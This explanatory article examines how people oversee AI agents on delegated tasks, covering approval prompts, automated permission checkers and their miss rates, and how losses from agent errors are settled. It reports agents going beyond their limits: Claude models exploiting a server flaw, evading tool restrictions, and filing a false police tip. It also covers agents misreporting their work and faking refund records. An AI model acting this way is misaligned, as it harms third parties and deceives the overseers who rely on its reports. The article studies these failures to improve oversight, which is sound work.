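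There are good reasons to doubt that the gap is this large in ordinary use. Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to make it the default. The testers worked in a practice environment, and a programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. The task was coding, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The check was built to recognize such commands and may do less well with a purchase that is harmless but unwanted. The experiment also didn't count false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The people's 13.6% is still not a good result, but the check's 89% is a poor guide to how it would perform on a shopping errand.

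Anthropic's data from real work suggest the same thing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

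### Fewer prompts that say more

People catch more forbidden requests when the prompt gives them enough detail to judge. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken the user's rules. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoices into a file called "report.csv" and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a short prompt hides the problem.

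Volunteers who saw short prompts approved 55% of the forbidden requests. Those who instead saw the user's original limit, the exact action, and how the file had been created approved 24.2%. They took longer to decide (a median of 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3) and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8% instead of 91.7%). Volunteers who saw the same facts in a plain chronological log approved 32.5% of the forbidden requests. The difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be chance, so most of the benefit seems to come from having the facts at all.

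Half the requests these volunteers saw were forbidden, so they probably paid more attention than someone who sees one forbidden request in a hundred. The extra 17 seconds is a short delay before buying a flight, but over 50 prompts it adds up to 14 minutes.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday delegation. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action, and another saw only the actions an AI model referred to them. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending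 or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve everything | Model filters the prompts | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst because people mostly used them to postpone the decision. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the extra actions when prompted. The model filter referred all seven extra actions to users, who approved 46% of them.

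Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller who didn't ask for insurance may still want it when offered, but Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach. Nobody was spending real money. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups aren't perfectly comparable. Still, a user who knows they don't want extras is better off choosing "never", because "ask" protects them only if they are prepared to refuse.

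### Approving a plan

Users reject 39% of plans, so they are evidently reading them. A plan arrives once, before the agent has done anything, and describes the job in terms the user can recognize. But the rejection rate doesn't show how many bad plans users would catch. A programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps in plans as it did in prompts.

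Approving a plan also leaves the details open. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Devin, a coding agent, among the systems in which the user approves the plan once instead of approving each step. A traveller might approve "Find a ticket under $450 and buy it" and never see that the ticket has a one-hour connection. If the agent stopped again before paying, the traveller would see the connection.

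People can read carefully and still follow the agent's lead. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, their choices should have matched the assigned option no more than about half the time. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, because such decisions often have several reasonable answers. But a user who approves an agent's plan for buying home insurance may also be adopting the agent's priorities, including any bias toward a particular seller.

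### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

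Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. It also reports that people stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

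The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It most often paused to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), while 11% of pauses were to request approval before an action. These stops help people who aren't watching, but only if the agent detects that it needs help, which it can fail to do, as the tests with duplicate flight reservations showed.

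Watching an agent work is more useful when it is coding than when it is shopping. A programmer can often see a mistake developing over several minutes and restore an earlier version of the file. A shopping agent can place an order in a second, and a user who was busy with another task sees only the confirmation. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, six of the eight participants said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control.

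### How a second model decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how the software sorts actions. Claude Code can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the second model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews it again, this time reasoning through the case before deciding.

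The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get a bad action approved. When the second model blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

The second look reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. But the full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the quick decision alone. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

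In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated vague approval as consent. If a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the checker could treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned. Prior approval of a similar action caused the same mistake. A human assistant told to "sort out the travel" can make this mistake too, but would probably call before cancelling someone else's hotel booking.

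OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that with this feature the agent stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewing model approved 99.1% of the requests it received in ordinary use, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users, and denied 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent went too far. A high approval rate is worrying only if the reviewer also approves bad requests, so the planted command was a better test than the usage data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the feature does not guarantee security and that testers had found ways to mislead it.

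### Limits that nobody told the checker

A permission checker that recognizes dangerous actions well can still be poor at recognizing unauthorized ones. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on maintenance jobs with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one job, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

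The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of such out-of-scope actions, and none blocked them significantly more often than it blocked permitted actions. The cause was usually missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Replacing each checker with a stronger model from the same company didn't reliably help. Claude Code's misses fell, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the software treats a refusal as a block.

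Stating the limits helped a great deal. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying which files, jobs or branches the agent could touch, and then submitted the same actions again. The table shows the results for all 143 out-of-scope actions and for permitted ones:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | From 67% to 8% | From 42% to 2% |
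| Codex | From 92% to 20–26% | From 10% to 3% |
| Qwen Code | From 80% to 20% | From 29% to 2% |

When the agents repeated the whole jobs with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Stating the limits clearly therefore did more than any change to the checker. However, these limits were complete and correct because the researchers wrote them from the answer key, whereas a user may forget to mention one.

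Some errors remained even when the checker had the limits. In one run, the Codex checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. That reasoning would be troubling for purchases, because a checker could use it to approve a $45 kettle the user didn't ask for.

### Oversight or a second delegation?

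A user who relies on an automated approver delegates twice, first letting one piece of software choose the actions and then letting another decide whether the user would consent to them. The approver works from much the same messages as the agent, so if the user left something out, both have to guess. The same company often supplies both.

Suppose the café owner who sends an assistant to buy flour also has a bookkeeper approve the orders. The bookkeeper may well stop an absurd order or a theft, but can't enforce the twenty-sack limit if the owner never mentioned it. The owner is still overseeing the purchases if they set the bookkeeper's rules, hear about refused orders and look through the approved ones now and then. If they do none of this, they are no longer overseeing the purchases.

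The same conditions apply to software. Claude Code lets users and organizations specify additional actions that the checker must never approve and outside services that they trust. People who use these settings exercise control through the checker, while those who keep the standard settings rely on Anthropic's judgment, which may be better than their own attention after 50 prompts.

More people now rely on auto mode without having chosen it. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, although people who had set another default could keep it. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except in a configuration for health data. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following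 week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

The October change extends the approach beyond the product for which the evidence is strongest. Anthropic says the August figures are for Claude Code, and that it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products. But a check that reliably stops a database deletion may not catch a restaurant booking the user would regret. Even for coding, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. If a default approver lets a bad action through, it will also be harder to say that the user approved that action.

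### When browser and shopping agents stop

Consumer agents differ in what makes them stop and who then decides. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agents in 2025, including ChatGPT Agent and the general-purpose agent Manus, and found that they rarely asked users to confirm that the work so far was correct. Some paused when they couldn't continue, for instance because they lacked a password or payment details. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that Manus and ChatGPT Actions, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, use prompts that amount to "Allow this action?" with no context.

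Codex can also use a browser. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, opening a new website there requires approval, which the reviewing model can give instead of the user. Requests to operate other apps on the computer still go to the user.

| System | What makes it stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and Manus, as tested in 2025 | Missing login or payment details | The user |
| Codex's browser with Auto-review | A new website | A second model |
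| Codex operating other apps | Permission to use an app | The user |
| Most Claude apps, by default since late October 2026 | An action the check considers risky | A second model, which blocks it |
| Google's AP2 payment protocol | The final basket, or limits set beforehand | The user |

A pause for payment details can be mistaken for a confirmation step, but the agent no longer pauses once the user saves a card, which is how the agent in the earlier example could buy an unwanted shirt. Stopping only at new websites has a similar weakness, because the agent would stop before opening an unfamiliar shop, which costs nothing, but may not stop before placing an expensive order at a shop it has used for months. AP2 puts the stop closest to the payment, but only at shops that support it.

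OpenAI says the way it runs Codex lets developers move quickly on low-risk actions while making higher-risk ones explicit. For a household, the actions worth stopping for are mostly paying, sending something to another person, cancelling or deleting, and agreeing to anything that renews. A useful payment prompt would show the full price, the refund terms and any assumption the agent made, such as that an hour is enough to clear customs.

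Four prompts of that kind would take just over two minutes if each took 33 seconds, as it did for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers. That is reasonable for an errand that saves 40 minutes. But someone who delegates a dozen errands a day would face 48 prompts, close to the number after which Anthropic's testers missed almost everything. That person would do better to let the agent make small, refundable purchases under a hard cap without asking, and have it ask only about the flight.

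## Reviewing what the agent did

Someone who buys a kettle themselves knows most of what a reviewer would want to know, including the price, the shop, the kettles they passed over, and that they didn't open any new accounts. If they delegate the purchase to an agent, they get the kettle and a short message, and have to reconstruct steps they never saw to check anything else.

An agent's report on an errand is often the only account of it that anyone reads, and the software that wrote the report may also have made a mistake in the errand. A shopper can see that the wrong kettle has arrived. But if the agent wrongly reports that it has cancelled a subscription, the user may not find out until the next charge.

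### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts that 82,951 people wrote in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They were looking for *agentic delegation failures*, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. This can happen even when the finished work is fine, as it was for many of the students who felt delegation regret. Cases where a model isn't good enough to fix a bug don't count.

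The researchers first found 120 posts describing such failures and sorted them into categories. They then had an AI model look for types they had missed, until it found no more. The result was a list of 23 categories in seven groups, which they call the MANDATE taxonomy. Finally, GPT-5.1 classified the whole collection and found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures. Eight categories account for three-quarters of them:

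| What the agent did, according to users | Number | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the plan or the expected steps | 763 | 11.5% |
| Misreported its own actions | 679 | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the job needed | 603 | 9.1% |
| Went beyond the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
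| Stopped before the job was complete | 301 | 4.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |

These percentages are shares of the failures people reported. They aren't failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks these people delegated without trouble. The first row, for example, doesn't mean that agents get stuck in 15.4% of their jobs. In a check against human judgments of 95 posts, 95% of the labels GPT-5.1 assigned were right, averaged across the categories, but it found only 66% of the failures that people identified.

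Over the 18 months, the share of reports about agents that didn't follow instructions or plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7%. The share about agents that ran too long, wasted resources or stopped early rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and users responded by giving them longer jobs. That is plausible, although when one share falls, the others together must rise.

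### The failures people expect to miss

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 heavy users of agents. Each participant read a description and a short scenario for five of the 23 categories of failure. For each, they said whether they had experienced it and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate again.

Before seeing any scenarios, the participants were asked to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 recalled a specific delegation failure, and those failures covered 14 of the 23 categories. After the participants read the scenarios, each category was recognized from experience by at least one person. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery and apology had encountered it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. This is a good reason to review an agent's work from a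 written checklist instead of from memory.

The survey also confirms that the Reddit figures don't measure how common each failure is. A category's share of the Reddit reports was almost uncorrelated with the share of participants who had experienced it (Spearman's ρ = 0.03, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and −1 means they are opposite).

People considered the more severe failures harder to notice (ρ = −0.61, *p* = 0.002). Bypassing a security control averaged 4.24 out of 5 for severity and exposing private information 4.14, while asking for permission too often averaged 1.93. Other severe failures that people expected to miss were taking consequential steps without asking, giving other agents too much power, and misreporting work. A user sees at once that an agent asks too many questions, but may never find out that it sent a customer list to the wrong company. The problems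 users notice are therefore a poor guide to what they need to check.

The true correlation may be weaker than −0.61. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and 178 of the 365 ratings came from people who hadn't experienced the failure in question. They tended to imagine it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had experienced it. Rare failures had more of these ratings, which could produce part of the correlation. On the other hand, people can only report failures they noticed. Only one of 14 participants reported a leak of private information, but others may have had one without knowing.

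Mittal and colleagues also asked participants what they would change after each failure. Among people who had experienced the failure, the most common long-term remedy was to improve the instructions (36% of the changes). People also tightened an agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority, and turned to checking by hand after it misreported its work or gamed a test. Better instructions are easy to write, but they do little to stop an agent from ignoring them, which was the second most common complaint on Reddit.

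One participant listed every line the agent had changed, discarded all the changes and redid the repair by hand. This person now reviews the changes directly "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed." Another limits the time and number of attempts, and stops the agent if it repeats itself. Both had thrown away work, yet they rated the failures "slightly serious" and "not at all serious", so even failures that users rate as minor can waste a lot of effort.

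The sample limits how far these results apply to household errands. The most active Reddit communities were about coding, and 45% of the survey participants worked in software engineering and 32% in research. People who use agents to shop or book travel have nothing like the tools that show programmers every changed line in seconds, so they may miss more than these participants did. There is little research to help them so far. Mittal and colleagues found 214 papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar efforts related to these failures, but only 20 studied agents that act for a user and have to meet that user's expectations.

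### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Even a principal with excellent records can fail to notice what its agent has done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. They also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. The models were working for Anthropic, so it was both the developer and the principal.

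On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted a message claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The website didn't include a description, and the model had seen nobody.

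Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A reviewer who looked only for broken rules might have passed this run, but one who asked whether a software test should be sending witness statements to the police would have failed it.

The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the model submitted the form. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

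Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. In this case, the spam filter prevented harm by keeping the false tip from detectives, but that also made a complaint less likely. A buyer would notice an unwanted kettle when it arrived or appeared on a bank statement. The tip produced nothing that would lead Anthropic back to the test, so Anthropic had to search its own records to find the case.

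Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning when the model can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explains the false tip less well, since no restriction blocked the model. Anthropic is changing its training, and has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

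A search of the records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access. But it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed some transcripts. Anthropic found those in August while gathering files for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and they contained the fourth break-in, which happened in January.

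Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found no other cases as serious. The record of the January break-in had existed for months, but the first search had left it out.

### A review procedure

A household has far fewer errands to check than Anthropic does. Suppose that on Monday a user asks an agent to book a hotel for Friday and Saturday nights for at most $300 in total, cancel a gym membership, and email a colleague the user's arrival time. By evening the agent reports that all three are done.

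The user should reread the original request before reading the agent's message, because people who start with the message tend to check only what it mentions. Suppose the request was for two nights at no more than $300 in total, and the agent reports a room at $140 a night. The price sounds fine, but taxes could push the total past $300. The user should compare the result with each condition in the request, including any the message doesn't mention.

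The next step is to check records that the agent didn't write:

| Errand | Where to check | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Book the hotel | The hotel's own booking page and the card account | Before free cancellation ends on Wednesday |
| Cancel the gym | The gym's account page | Before the next payment |
| Email the colleague | The sent folder | The same evening |

A record is much less useful if the agent can change it. In one scenario that Mittal and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write from real users' reports, an agent processed customer refunds. After the company changed its security keys, the agent could no longer use the payment service, so it edited the refund records in the company's database. The database then listed refunds that had never been paid, and the user discovered this only in a routine audit. The payment service's list of payments would have revealed the problem. The bank's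 record of a hotel charge is likewise better evidence than a confirmation in a mailbox that the agent manages. Signed receipts, where a shop provides them, are also hard to alter unnoticed.

Asking the agent to check its own work is a weak test. In another scenario, an assistant reviewed code it had written and found no real problems, but a different model found three faults in one pass. A second model helping with the review should see the original request and the outside records. Otherwise it may repeat the first agent's mistakes.

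To find actions they didn't request, the user can check the day's sent messages, card charges, new accounts, calendar changes and altered files, and match each one to an errand. Comparing the result with the request won't reveal these actions. A $12 charge for travel insurance doesn't belong to any of the three errands. If the provider supplies a log, the user can skip the page loads and look for payments, messages, deletions and submitted forms. A search for submitted forms could have found the Philadelphia tip in July.

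Providers could make this step much easier. Mittal and colleagues recommend grouping an agent's actions by the goals the user set, instead of listing them chronologically. They also suggest giving users screenshots or short video replays as evidence of what happened. A user could watch a replay of the gym's cancellation page in seconds, but it would be reliable evidence only if the provider's system, not the agent, produced it.

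Because checking takes time, it makes sense to review every errand that is expensive or hard to reverse, but only a random sample of the routine ones. The sample should be random because a user who checks only suspicious errands will miss problems in the ones that look safe.

A small sample of an agent's errands can miss its mistakes. If the agent gets a fraction *p* of its routine errands wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one mistake is about 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of ten has a 40% chance of including a mistake, and the user would have to check 45 errands to raise this to 90%. Sampling is therefore good for finding habits, such as adding insurance to every booking, but not rare disasters. A user who finds a mistake should check other errands of the same kind. In one scenario, an agent reported creating a document that turned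 out to be empty, and the user then had to recheck all the other successes it had reported in that session.

The best time for a review depends on how long the user can still reverse the action. Someone who reviews all their errands on Sunday evening would discover a problem with the hotel after staying there. It is safer to note each deadline for reversing an action when delegating the errand, and to review the work before the earliest one. An early check can help even with the email, which nobody can unsend. If the user finds on Monday evening that the agent gave the wrong arrival time, they can still send a correction before the colleague drives to the station on Friday.

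## Working out who pays for a mistake

A review may uncover a mistake that has already cost money. Suppose a user asks an agent to replace a $30 water filter, and the agent orders the wrong model for $60. The shop delivers it, but it doesn't fit. The user has lost the full $60, not the $30 difference, because they still have to buy the right filter.

Returning the filter is usually the cheapest remedy. Suppose return postage costs the user $8 and the shop paid $36 for the filter. After a return, the shop can sell it again. If the user instead keeps the filter unused and gets the card payment reversed by disputing it (a *chargeback*), the shop loses $36 plus any dispute fee.

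If the shop refuses the return, the user can try to recover the money from the bank, the shop or the agent's provider. These claims fall under different rules, so a user whose bank rightly refuses a refund may still have a good case against the provider.

### Claiming the money back from the bank

US law limits what consumers lose to unauthorized payments, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). The card networks' "zero liability" rules can reduce this to nothing. These protections work well against a thief. Whether they cover the filter depends on how the agent paid:

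| How the agent paid | Does the payment count as unauthorized? | Who probably bears the $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card | Probably not, because the user gave the agent access to the account | The user |
| Credit card | Probably not, because the agent had at least apparent authority | The user, unless a dispute about the goods succeeds |
| Transfer from a business account | It rarely matters, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | The business |
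| Stablecoin | It makes no difference, because there is no refund procedure | The user |

Regulation E covers debit cards. FBT Gibbons, whose own example is an agent that buys the wrong filter at double the price, explains that an unauthorized transfer is one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority. The user never gave the agent authority to buy this filter, but the regulation excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given an *access device*, meaning a card, a code or another way into the account. Goodwin concludes that the law presumes such a transfer is authorized even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. In the same way, a parent who gives a teenager a bank card and PIN to withdraw $30 can't make the bank replace the $60 the teenager takes out.

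The exclusion ends once the user tells the bank that the agent may no longer use the account. Telling the agent to stop, or deleting the card in the provider's app, may not be enough. The exclusion also shouldn't apply if the user never gave the agent access. The user would have a stronger claim if the agent found the card number in an old file, much as the Codex scripts used a key from a settings file.

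Arguing that software isn't a "person" who can receive an access device probably wouldn't help a user, because the provider is a company and it received the card details. If a court instead treated the agent as the user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Comet, the payment would be the user's own. FBT Gibbons reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation E, has not addressed the problem directly.

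Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, treats a payment as authorized if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The shop is in the same position as the mill that dealt with the café's buyer.

Regulation Z also lets consumers dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The shop can reply that it delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The user's better argument is that they never accepted the filter, which is plausible only if they reject it promptly and don't install it. They generally have to dispute the charge within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing it. Goodwin warns shops to expect customers who simply dislike the agent's choice to dispute charges on these grounds.

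Businesses have less protection. Suppose an office's agent orders the wrong filter and pays the supplier $60 by bank transfer. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, lets a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a secret key and a one-time code. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the business, even if nobody authorized it. The procedure checks whether the payment instruction came from the business, so a properly signed payment for the wrong filter would pass.

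Article 4A has an exception for a business that can prove the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through the business. The exception may cover an order sent by an outside hacker, but not one sent by an agent the business installed itself. The business would do better to restrict in advance what the bank may accept. If the bank has agreed in writing to a $40 limit on the agent's transfers and sends $60 anyway, it can't hold the business to the payment merely because the key and code were correct.

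Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets a website request payment from an agent and the agent send a signed stablecoin payment at once. Nobody has a right to reverse the payment. Some companies that issue stablecoins can freeze or undo a transaction, but they usually do so only for a court or government agency, and neither will step in over a $60 filter. To get a refund, the user has to rely on the shop's goodwill or sue.

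An agent told to find the lowest price might choose a payment method that saves $1 but gives up the right to dispute a $60 payment. The saving is worthwhile only if the user expects to need that right less than once in 60 such purchases. A user who doesn't want to make this calculation can tell the agent to pay only by credit card.

### Claiming against the shop

In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank credits the customer and normally recovers the money from the shop through the shop's bank. Who bears the loss depends heavily on the complaint. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which sells dispute software to shops, distinguishes claims of fraud from complaints about the purchase itself. The cardholder's bank typically bears a fraud loss if the agent paid through a card network's agent program with the proper checks. Otherwise, the shop bears it unless it wins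 the dispute. If the complaint is about the item, the shop bears the loss unless it can show that the order matched both its listing and the customer's instructions to the agent.

The filter purchase doesn't fit either kind of complaint well. It isn't fraud, because the user sent the agent shopping, and the filter is what the shop described. TinyFish, a newsletter on AI agents, found no category for agent errors in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution*, a Visa executive named Birwadker wonders how the dispute process would handle an agent that was asked for a blue bag and bought a black one. According to The American Bazaar, Jack Forestell thinks Visa will still ask whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the shop processed it correctly, but he sees a new difficulty when both did their part and "something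 happened in the middle that caused a problem."

Sometimes the mistake is clearly the shop's fault. Its listing might have said that the $60 filter fits the user's machine, or the shop might have received a signed mandate for the $30 model and shipped the $60 one. In either case the user has a good claim against the shop, and the agent's part in the purchase hardly matters.

Shops may refuse orders from agents before it is clear how these disputes turn out. Visa monitors merchants whose fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of their online card sales and total at least 1,500 a month. Chargeflow gives a hypothetical example of a shop where 0.6% of ordinary orders lead to a dispute. If agents placed 20% of the shop's orders and customers disputed 6% of those, the overall rate would rise to 1.68%. Nobody has published a real dispute rate for agent orders, but a large shop that fears reaching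 Visa's threshold has a reason to turn agents away even if it would win most of the disputes.

### What companies have written into their own rules

According to Chargeflow, rule 4.1.23.10 in the October 24, 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does. TinyFish quotes the rule's wording, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Taken literally, this would make the user pay for the $60 filter.

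The rule probably doesn't reach that far. Visa describes its rulebook as governing the participation of its financial institution clients, so it doesn't bind cardholders directly, and a card network can't take away their rights under Regulation Z. A user may still have agreed to something similar, because TinyFish lists a cardholder's acknowledgment of responsibility among Visa's requirements for agent payments. Chargeflow says Visa sets no special dispute procedure and doesn't tell banks how much weight to give the rule. The rule's most likely effect is to defeat a claim that the purchase was fraud, but the user could still complain that the item was wrong.

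Chargeflow reports that Visa also imposes duties on agent providers. An agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set, and an order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. If the user had set a $35 limit and the agent spent $60, the provider would have broken these rules and Visa could remove it from the program, but that wouldn't in itself refund the user's $60.

Mastercard has published no such rule, and Chargeflow found nothing about disputes on Mastercard's pages for its agent program. A bank has to handle a dispute over the filter under rules that Mastercard wrote for people.

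Target, the US retailer, changed its terms on March 22, 2026 to treat any order its own shopping assistant places as authorized by the customer. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) quotes a warning that Target does not guarantee the assistant "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances." Target expects customers to review everything the assistant does, including completed purchases. Its usual returns and exchanges still apply, which softens the policy. If the assistant orders the wrong filter, the customer can return it, but they may have to bear the cost of an item Target doesn't take back.

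American Express has gone furthest in the other direction, announcing a plan in April 2026 to cover agents' mistakes, Fortune (2026) reported. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection in its terms as one it will offer "in the future" on its US credit cards. The agent must be registered with American Express and must send it a statement, authenticated by the customer, of what the customer wanted. The customer must first try to return the item. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable costs resulting directly from the error.

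A claim for the filter would depend on the wording of that statement. "One replacement filter, model A12, no more than $35" would make the error easy to prove. American Express may refuse a claim if the request was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples, so the user who asked for a "decent kettle" might get nothing.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service that launched on November 13 and requires a security check, such as a fingerprint, for every purchase. Users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Chargeflow reports that, under the wallet's terms, OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. Each approval covers only the shop, items, amount and delivery details shown on the screen, and the user must approve again if an important detail changes. Showing the amount would probably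 prevent the $60 purchase, because most people expecting to pay $30 would notice the price. But if the wrong filter also cost $30, the user might approve it without checking the model number, and that approval would be good evidence for the shop in a dispute.

### Claiming against the provider

A user's rights are least clear against the agent's provider, even though the provider is the obvious company to blame for the agent's mistake. Goodwin considers the division of losses between customers and banks "sufficiently clear", but says that existing laws don't resolve what happens between a user and a provider when an agent exceeds its authority. Courts would have to apply general principles of contract and agency law case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

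The card system doesn't fill this gap. TinyFish points out that, under Visa's public rules, the provider supplies the payment token and the instructions but has no role in authorizing or settling the payment. The company that knows most about why the agent chose this filter therefore has no formal role in the dispute. The payment company Worldpay says fraud cases are handled reasonably well when the agent authenticates properly, but there is still no rule for shifting other losses between the parties.

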